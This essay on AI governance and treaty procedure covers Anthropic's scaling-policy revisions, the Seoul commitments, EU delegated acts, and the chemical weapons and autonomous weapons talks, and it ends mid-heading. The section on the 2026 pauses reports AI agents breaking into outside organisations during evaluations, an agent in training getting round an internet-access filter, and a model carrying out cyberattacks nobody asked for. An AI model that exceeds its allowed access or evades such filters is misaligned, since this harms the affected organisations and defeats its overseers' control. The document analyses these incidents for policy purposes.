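AI companies have made staged commitments to the public instead of to one another. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 described more dangerous models and the safeguards they would need. Anthropic did not define level 4 because it thought definitions written so early would not last.

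Instead of defining level 4, Anthropic made what it called "iterative commitments". It promised to write the tests for level 4 before it trained any model that reached level 3, and so on up the scale. It also promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. On paper this was stronger than Intelsat's arrangement, because Anthropic's own policy barred it from continuing if it failed to write the next definition, whereas Intelsat's satellites kept working on the old terms if its members failed to agree.

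But Anthropic could change the policy with the approval of its board and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors. In October 2024 it issued a second version without the promise to define each level in advance. In its notes on the changes, Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards.

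That objection is reasonable. A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate AI research, so one number for both is clumsy. But the new duty was much looser. An outsider could ask whether the level 4 tests required by the old duty existed and get a yes or no, but it is hard to tell whether a company has properly reconsidered a list.

Anthropic defined further thresholds in March 2025, including one beyond level 3 for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had not yet set out in detail what level 4 safeguards would involve. About a week before the release, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. The change mattered, even if few companies could have met the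 original standard, because theft by such an insider is one of the likelier ways to lose a model.

When a promise like this comes due, a company can write the missing rule, stop and wait, or change the promise, and it will usually do whichever harms it least. Suppose the harm to the company would be 5 for writing the rule, 50 for stopping, and 2 for changing the promise, because of lost trust. It would change the promise. If an outside body had to approve any change, and this raised the harm from changing the promise to 20, the company would write the rule. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a heavy penalty for stopping does not force a decision if the company can easily remove the penalty. By contrast, no Intelsat member could delete the 1969 deadline by itself.

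In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses*.

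A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while several others carry on, the danger may hardly fall, and the careful company loses its influence over what comes next. But anyone could have made that argument in 2023, when Anthropic first gave the pledge. The argument also applies most strongly when competition is close, which is when people outside the company would most want the pledge to hold, so they can't rely much on one that lapses once a rival catches up.

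### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the US, Europe, Asia and the Middle East tried a shared version of this approach. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

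METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, so about 60% of the signatories had kept their promise by around the deadline. About half of the twelve appeared in the last few weeks before the summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted some companies to publish. A few, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, already existed when the companies signed.

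Sixty per cent is unimpressive for a promise that only required a document, and well below the four-in-five chance of a return that made waiting worthwhile in the earlier illustration. The 60 per cent is also generous, because it counts a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but did so in August 2025, about three months late.

Under the commitments, no one was responsible for collecting or judging the frameworks, and a company that published nothing lost only some goodwill. The US government was waiting for the Intelsat committee's report, but in Paris the French hosts were more interested in investment and adoption. The companies that had missed the deadline did not have to explain themselves.

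### Who ended the 2026 pauses?

By the summer of 2026 the leading companies were pausing some of their work, usually in immediate response to an accident rather than because a policy threshold had been reached. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused some of the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

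Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It stopped this work even though, five months earlier, it had given up its general pledge to pause.

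OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

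Each company set its own conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. On 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run, METR and the safety group Redwood Research published reports on the July attack. They were investigating what the agents had done, and neither organisation appears to have had a say in the restart. For Anthropic's pause, there seems to have been no comparable outside report on whether the fixes were adequate.

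A threshold did play a part in OpenAI's handling of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in the 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that if a model reached the "Critical" level, the company would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Much like Anthropic's original promise, this required the missing rule to be written before the next step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at that level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it declared that the model had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its most powerful cyber abilities.

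So the promise did force OpenAI to make a decision quickly, but the company also measured the risk, wrote the safeguards and approved the release itself, while it had a very valuable product waiting to be released. UK government testers later reported that a version of Astra without its cyber filters carried out attacks that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. This doesn't show that the released version is unsafe, because it has the filters, but an outside judge would have wanted this kind of evidence before the release.

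Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on 12 September for independent evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. These evaluators could see whether a company had met its condition for resuming after a pause, which nobody outside can see now. The condition would have to be specific enough to check, which "when we are confident" is not. On the day it pauses, a company could publish the tests that its new safeguards must pass, and agree not to restart until the evaluators confirm the results.

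## Who may change the rules later, and by what vote?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because its own board could amend the policy. Laws and treaties tend to have the opposite problem, because so many people must agree to a change that an outdated rule can stay in force long after most of them would have replaced it. Drafters can avoid this by reserving the power to amend for a particular body, but that body may use it to weaken the rules.

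### Why ordinary amendment is slow

Amending an EU law normally requires another law, which the Commission must propose and the European Parliament and the Council must both pass. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force.

Treaties can be even harder to change, because governments usually have to ratify each amendment at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. To amend its main text, a majority of all members must vote in favour with none against, and then every government that voted in favour, at least 97 in total, must ratify the change. If each government independently had a 99% chance of ratifying within five years, the chance that all 97 would do so is about 38%. If all 193 voted in favour, the chance would fall to about 14%, so an amendment with more support would be less likely to take effect within five years.

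A reserved procedure removes some of these steps. A small council may decide instead of the whole membership, and a change may need only a majority or may pass unless somebody objects. Governments don't have to ratify again, because they agreed when they joined to accept later changes. They accept this only for narrow subjects, since hardly any government would let a majority of others bind it on any issue.

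### What the European Commission may change

The EU treaties let legislators authorise the Commission to change "non-essential elements" of a law by a *delegated act*. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use delegated acts to update the paperwork developers must prepare and the checks their systems must pass. It also has more important powers over the list of high-risk uses and the most capable models.

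The list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use within one of these areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed. It must weigh factors such as how much harm the use has already caused, how much people depend on the result, and how easily someone can correct a mistake. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection. It cannot add a ninth area, and therapy chatbots, which it marked for monitoring in its 2026 review, probably fit none of the eight, so treating them as high-risk would probably take a new law.

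The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, if the models have "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024), the Commission must change this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and amend the criteria it uses to designate them.

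Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act. Either can stop the act alone. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and the Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Because these thresholds count all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting against an objection.

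In July 2022, Parliament voted on a motion to block a delegated act on another subject. The act classed some gas and nuclear power projects as environmentally sustainable investments, which many members thought absurd. The motion failed, with 278 votes for and 328 against. It needed 353 votes in favour, so it would have failed even if nobody had voted against it. The subject was more than a technical detail, although it had gone through a procedure meant for non-essential matters.

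The Commission's power under the AI Act also has an end date. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it by autumn 2028, at least nine months before it ends. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke it at any time. The power under Section 702, the American surveillance law, ended because Congress did nothing, whereas the Commission's power continues if nobody acts. The end date therefore gives legislators a chance to reconsider the power but little reason to do so.

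The Commission has been slow to use these powers. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, described the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments since the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, so the Commission had not amended the text by delegated act in those two years. There is no sign that it had done so by late November 2026.

### What took a new law

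The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal.

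A delegated act might not have been much quicker, since the Commission has to draft it, consult on it and then wait three to six months for objections. The institutions moved quickly on the Omnibus because the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August, and neither the technical standards nor many of the national authorities were ready. The bigger advantage of the delegated procedure is that the Commission's text passes unless a large majority opposes it.

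Several of the Omnibus's changes were outside the Commission's delegated powers. The Commission cannot amend the bans in Article 5, so adding the ban on sexual deepfakes took a new law. So did changing the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. The new definition leaves out AI used only for things like convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. Legislators also took machinery out of the main part of the Act. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery rules by delegated act.

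The Commission wanted to decide when the postponed high-risk requirements would start, once the standards were ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates instead. But they gave the Commission a new power to relax the rules. By August 2027 it must identify products for which other EU laws already provide equal protection, and limit the AI Act's requirements for them without reducing the overall level of protection.

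### How the ozone treaty tightens its own limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can change the limits or dates for a chemical already on its lists through an *adjustment*, which binds every member. They can also add new chemicals through an *amendment*, but this binds only the governments that ratify it.

A government must propose an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, and it binds even those that voted against it. A government that can't accept the result can leave the treaty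 on a year's notice, but it would then face the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members.

The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996. In 2007 the members brought forward by about ten years the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs.

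The members reached consensus on all of these and have never used the two-thirds vote. Having that option may still have helped, because a government that holds out has less bargaining power if the others can outvote it.

Adding chemicals has been much slower. HFCs, another replacement, don't harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. The members agreed to add them in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which took effect in 2019 for those that had ratified it. The United States joined only in October 2022.

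The Protocol's adjustment rules work partly because members have a reason to return to the subject. They meet every year, and expert panels must assess the science at least every four years. The rules let members act quickly on that evidence, and most of the lead time comes from the meeting cycle.

A treaty vote that binds governments is not always enforceable in their own courts. In 2006 an American appeals court held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was a political commitment and not law that American courts could enforce. The decision was not one of the Protocol's binding adjustments, but the case is a warning for any AI treaty that expects later votes to bind companies directly. Member states would probably need domestic laws that give those votes legal force.

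### Adding nerve agents to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of the Convention's three lists, or schedules. Governments must declare the chemicals on these schedules and open them to inspection. Members can change the schedules by a simplified route if the change is "administrative or technical".

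A member sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The 41-member Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council favours the proposal, it passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. If a member does object, the next conference of all the members decides, by a two-thirds majority of those voting if it can't reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect after 180 days. Without an objection, the process takes at most about 420 days, or fourteen months.

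In the US Senate, Rand Paul's objection was enough to end the chemical plant programme, but under the Convention a lone objector can only cause a delay, because the conference can outvote it.

Members first used the procedure for changing the schedules after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers had used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists that were not on the schedules. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals. Russia, which denied involvement in the attack, proposed its own list.

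The Council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but an objection meant that the conference had to decide. On 27 November the conference adopted it by consensus, along with a revised version of the Russian proposal. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

That is fast for a treaty, but the members had waited a long time to start. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, spoke publicly about it in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008. Governments had reasons not to advertise the formulas, so the delay was not simply neglect. But the Convention set no date by which members had to reconsider the schedules, and they did so only when an attack prompted them.

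The gap did less harm than it might have, because the general ban already covered Novichoks. The 2018 attack was as illegal as it would have been in 2020. But under the old schedules, states had no duty to declare these chemicals or accept inspections.

| | EU delegated act | Montreal adjustment | Chemical weapons schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | All members, at a meeting | Executive Council, then all members if one objects |
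| Vote | Passes unless Parliament or the Council objects | Consensus, or two-thirds with most of both country groups | Passes if nobody objects; otherwise consensus or two-thirds |
| Wait before it takes effect | Up to six months for objections | Normally six months | Normally 180 days |
| Needs the ordinary route | New bans, new high-risk areas, most definitions | New chemicals | The general ban and other main articles |
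| Use so far | Apparently none under the AI Act | Several rounds, mostly tightening | Nerve agents, 2019 |

### When a legal definition goes out of date

In a 2024 article, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI used the term "governance misspecification" for what happens when technology breaks the link between a proxy, such as a computing threshold, and the risk that lawmakers care about.

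*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law about home copying that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In 1999 an appeals court held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player, largely because the player copied music from a computer.

SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough that the bill very likely would not have covered the model.

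The bill covered only models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a cost figure. A state agency could reset the computing threshold but not the cost figure, so it could not have extended the bill to cheap models by lowering the computing threshold. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost figure to reassure start-ups that the law would only affect very large businesses. The figure would have reassured them because no official could change it.

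Computing thresholds are also difficult for an agency to update, because they become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose that each year the largest training runs use four times as much computing, and the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds. After three years, the largest run is 64 times bigger, but matching the original leading models takes only a twenty-seventh of the computing it once did. A threshold of 10^25 operations that once covered only the leading models now covers many ordinary ones, and it misses models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

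The threshold should rise to about 6 × 10^26 if the law is aimed at whichever models are furthest ahead, but fall to about 4 × 10^23 if it is aimed at every model above a certain level of ability. The growth rates behind these figures are only illustrative, but an agency that updates the threshold is still deciding what the law is for, which is not a technical question.

The EU now faces this choice over its regulatory threshold for AI models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note had made reviewing the threshold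 a priority for 2026 and ranked the criteria for designating systemic-risk models lower.

If the Commission raises the threshold first, it will rely more on individual designation to cover efficient but dangerous models, under criteria it has not updated. Revising the threshold and the criteria together would be less risky.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use computing thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. They favored this use because computing is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training. The AI Act roughly follows this approach. A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. As with the ban on chemical weapons, a broad definition limits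 the damage when the list or number is out of date, provided someone applies it.

Winter and Bullock would generally leave the definition of a "frontier model" to a regulator, since it can revise the definition faster and more reliably than a legislature. They admit that agencies are less accountable to voters. They also criticise the AI Act because its drafters wrote the choice to regulate models instead of companies into the law itself. It is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. In July 2025 the Commission's guidelines suggested that a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission can issue guidelines more quickly than a delegated act, but neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them.

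American law makes the accountability problem harder. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency power over AI development, because courts expect clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher also doubt that ordinary agency rulemaking can keep pace with AI.

Congress could not simply copy the EU's objection procedure. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. Both chambers must pass a resolution to overturn an agency's definition, and the president can veto it. A president who supports the definition can therefore protect it with the votes of just over a third of one chamber.

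### Can a procedure allow tightening only?

One safeguard against later weakening is a one-way rule, which lets officials make a standard stricter but not looser. American law on the energy efficiency of appliances has such a rule. In January 2001, at the end of the Clinton administration, the Department of Energy issued a stricter standard for home air conditioners. The Bush administration replaced it with a weaker one, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this, and the stricter standard stood.

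The rule binds the department but not Congress, which could repeal it at any time. It still forces anyone who wants a weaker standard to win votes for it in public.

A one-way rule also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose officials review a standard five times, with a 20% chance each time that they tighten it by mistake. The chance of at least one lasting mistake is about 67%. Under a two-way rule, the next review could correct the mistake, but officials could also weaken a good standard to please an industry. If the chance of that is 10% at each review, the chance that it happens at least once in five reviews is about 41%. Which danger is worse depends on the subject. A needlessly strict limit on AI help with biological weapons would do little harm compared with a weak one, whereas needless paperwork for every high-risk system could cost thousands of companies money for decades.

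The rule also requires agreement on which direction is stricter. That is easy for air conditioners and CFCs, but not for the EU's computing threshold. Raising the threshold frees some developers from duties, yet leaving it alone makes the law apply to more models every year than its drafters intended. A one-way rule would stop the Commission from raising it, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law.

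The Montreal Protocol has no strict rule that adjustments can only tighten controls. In 2018 its members used an adjustment to allow small amounts of HCFCs for a few extra purposes, including some fire-protection equipment and medical sprays for burns. The exception was sensible, and the members could not have made it by adjustment under such a rule.

Under the AI Act, the Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list, but not if that lowers the "overall level of protection". This limit is better than none, but it is vague. The Commission could remove one use, strengthen the rules for another, and argue that overall protection was unchanged, and a court would be reluctant to overrule that judgment. A more useful rule would require an independent scientific panel to publish its opinion before any change that removes duties from developers.

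Treaty drafters could require more votes to remove a rule than to add one. In a treaty with 20 members, 14 votes might be enough to add a dangerous ability to the list that AI developers must test for, while removing one might take 18. Any three members could then block a removal, even of an entry that no longer made sense, so drafters might let an entry expire after ten years unless 14 members vote to keep it.

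Reserving changes to a particular procedure does not protect a law from the legislature that wrote it. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements and narrowed a key definition through the ordinary legislative procedure, with more than seven votes in favour for every one against. If a large majority wants weaker rules, limiting the Commission's powers will delay them by only a few months.

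## How is a forum kept in being until the decision is due?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year, but most open questions about AI have no regular meeting at which governments could settle them. Someone has to create a forum and keep it going, perhaps for ten years, and it must still be able to decide when the decision is due.

To last until the decision is due, a forum needs a mandate that covers the question, and its members must include the governments or companies that the decision would bind. It also needs money, a few staff, a date for its next meeting, and a voting rule that allows a decision even when some members dislike it.

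The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has had almost all of this for decades. Its 65 members include every country with nuclear weapons, UN staff support it, and it meets for about 24 weeks a year. But it decides by consensus, and it has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Even then India blocked the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The test ban is still not in force, because several of the countries that must ratify it first, including India and the United States, have not done so.

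### Five mandates on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework treaty, and its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. They normally meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years.

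They have never had to create a forum from nothing, but they have had to keep renewing the working group's mandate.

| Agreed in | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the subject informally | A few days a year |
| 2016, Fifth Review Conference | Set up a formal expert group to explore possible recommendations | Ten days in 2017 |
| 2021, Sixth Review Conference | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" | Ten days in 2022 |
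| 2023, annual meeting | Formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus | Ten days a year, to the end of 2026 |
| 2026, Seventh Review Conference | Develop an instrument, by consensus, and recommend its legal status | Two years |

Each task is a little more ambitious than the one before, which is some progress. But the expert group, which any CCW member can join, was scheduled to meet for only fifty days from 2022 to 2026. The countries that wrote the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945 took about two months, starting from a draft the major powers had prepared.

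Money and scheduling have been weak points too. The group was due to hold its first session in August 2017 but did not meet until that November, because too many governments had not paid their dues. The ten days for 2022 depended on finances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In November 2025 the annual meeting of all the members was cut from three days to one. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and the delegates skipped the general debate. They did set dates for the expert group's two sessions in 2026 and for the review conference in November 2026. Without those dates, the group could not have finished its work before its mandate ended.

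The approaching end of the mandate seems to have helped members reach agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session.

Delegates weakened the text to reach consensus. Russian and American delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets selected by AI before a strike, according to *Россия не сняла возражений*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина. The German technology site heise reported, in an article reposted by HeadTopics as *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, that the agreed elements also lacked provisions on whether weapons are traceable, predictable and reliable.

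### What the consensus rule does

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one member can block a decision that the other 127 support. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing the 2021 conference from opening treaty negotiations. All four were investing heavily in military AI.

Consensus has worked before. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind people, when no army relied on them yet and few governments had much to lose. This is a reason to decide early about a weapon, but the chance to do that has mostly passed for autonomous weapons, because the countries that could build them have spent the intervening years doing so.

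The CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Its members added a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the 128 CCW members as ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Those members could have opened talks in November under a simple majority rule, but not under a two-thirds rule.

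Governments accept the consensus rule because it also protects them on other subjects. A country that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons may not want a majority to be able to restrict its mines or artillery. The rule also keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty without them would bind mostly countries that were not planning to use the weapons.

### The General Assembly as a second forum

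The states that want a treaty have taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass resolutions. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold a meeting on autonomous weapons. Officials from 96 countries attended it in New York in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Later, 156 states supported a 2025 resolution urging the CCW to complete its text "with a view to future negotiation".

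In October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The majority was about the same size in 2024, but only three states voted against then, and the United States, which has the largest military budget, was not one of them.

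A UN General Assembly resolution does not bind anyone to stop using a weapon, but it can start a negotiation, and some treaties have come about this way. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3.

States can also negotiate outside the UN. Norway began talks on cluster munitions in February 2007, after states in the CCW had failed to agree on the weapons, and the participants adopted a ban fifteen months later, in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited a similar period in Geneva to argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons need not take long.

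Moving a decision to a forum with an easier voting rule usually leaves out the members whose agreement matters most. More than 110 countries have joined the cluster munitions ban, for example, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war. The ban may still have mattered, because it led many governments to destroy their stockpiles and put pressure on manufacturers.

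### The Seventh Review Conference

The 2026 conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. No other government backed Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed it to block the agenda alone.

The main dispute was over how long to take and whether the result should be legally binding. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the delegates settled on two years at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

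The expert group will now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

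News reports conflict on where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK, relaying NPR, listed them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while The Guardian reported that both were resisting a binding law. The German foreign ministry's reply to heise may explain the difference. The ministry was willing to negotiate a binding protocol if it could win consensus, but did not rule out a weaker mandate that could, and a government can hold that position without deciding how much it wants the treaty.

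The treaty's opponents had a reason to accept some mandate. If the conference had ended without one, supporters would have had a strong argument for starting talks elsewhere, where neither Russia nor the United States would have a veto. A mandate that might lead to a treaty weakens that argument until the end of 2028. Some who accepted the mandate may not have been stalling. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had genuinely tried to find wording that everyone could accept.

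More talks are the easiest thing for a divided forum to agree on, so it usually responds to a deadline by renewing them. In 2021 the conference rejected an American proposal for two years of work on a code of conduct and agreed on ten days of talks instead. The revisit probability, q, looks high if it only means that delegates will meet again, but it is much lower if it means that they will decide while armies are still willing to change what they buy. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned before the conference that the weapons could become entrenched in military practice.

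To discourage another renewal, the General Assembly could decide by majority vote, well before 2028, to hold a treaty conference in early 2029 unless the CCW had adopted a binding protocol by then. Russia could still refuse to join the resulting treaty, but it could no longer count on a deadlock in Geneva to prevent one. Supporters of a treaty would also have to say in advance that they would accept one without the major military powers, which some may be unwilling to do.

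The dispute over autonomous weapons also kept the conference from its ordinary business. Members were supposed to review how well governments were complying with the existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms, but procedural objections prevented the review. A forum that members rely on for several subjects can therefore lose its ability to handle any of them while one dispute lasts.

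### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make rules for governments or companies, and both deal only with civilian uses, which leaves autonomous weapons to the CCW.

The panel has 40 experts who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They review existing research and write an annual summary that must be relevant to policy but not recommend any policy. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

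The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Under the dialogue's founding resolution, the Geneva session was to end with a summary written by its two co-chairs, and delegates did not have to agree on a text. The session therefore could not have settled anything, but no government could hold it up by refusing to agree.

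The dialogue's second session has a slightly stronger role. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies. The review, due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, is the obvious time to ask whether the dialogue should be able to adopt anything.

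The Assembly has separated the evidence from the argument about what to do with it. This may help the panel survive, because governments are less likely to attack a body that cannot order them to do anything. The panel could also make later decisions more accurate by giving a future decision-maker several years of comparable reports. But the AI panel has no such decision-maker to report to, only a discussion. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels, by contrast, matter because they report to members who can tighten the limits.

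Adding a decision rule now might do more harm than good. The United States already opposes the panel, and a body that could impose duties on the leading AI companies without their home government's support would be easy to ignore. More modestly, the dialogue could choose one question a year on which governments have to state their position in writing. That would at least show which decisions were close to agreement.

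### The AI summits

The AI summit series has no founding resolution, members, budget or permanent staff, but four summits took place in 27 months. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, with the Indian summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits attracted far more presidents and chief executives than meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) do.

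The AI summits have continued because a host gains prestige, perhaps some investment, and the chance to choose the subject. Britain called its summit at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. France then held an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit", and safety took up less of each agenda than it had at Bletchley. About sixty countries signed a declaration in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not.

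That freedom is convenient for hosts but bad for deferred decisions. Nobody in Paris had the job of checking whether companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul. A mandate would have fixed this with less effort than a treaty. As a condition of taking over, each host could agree to give the first session to whatever the last summit had left due, with a list of who had delivered and who had not. Hosts would have to be willing to do this, and a government courting AI companies may be reluctant to name those that missed a deadline.

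The advantage of informal summits over the CCW is that no country can block them. If Russia objects to an invitation, the host can ignore the objection. Summits suit announcements by those already willing, and they have given governments a reason to set up institutes that test AI models. But a dispute between the major powers needs a forum that all of them will still attend when they expect to lose something.

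### Asking voters whether to call a convention

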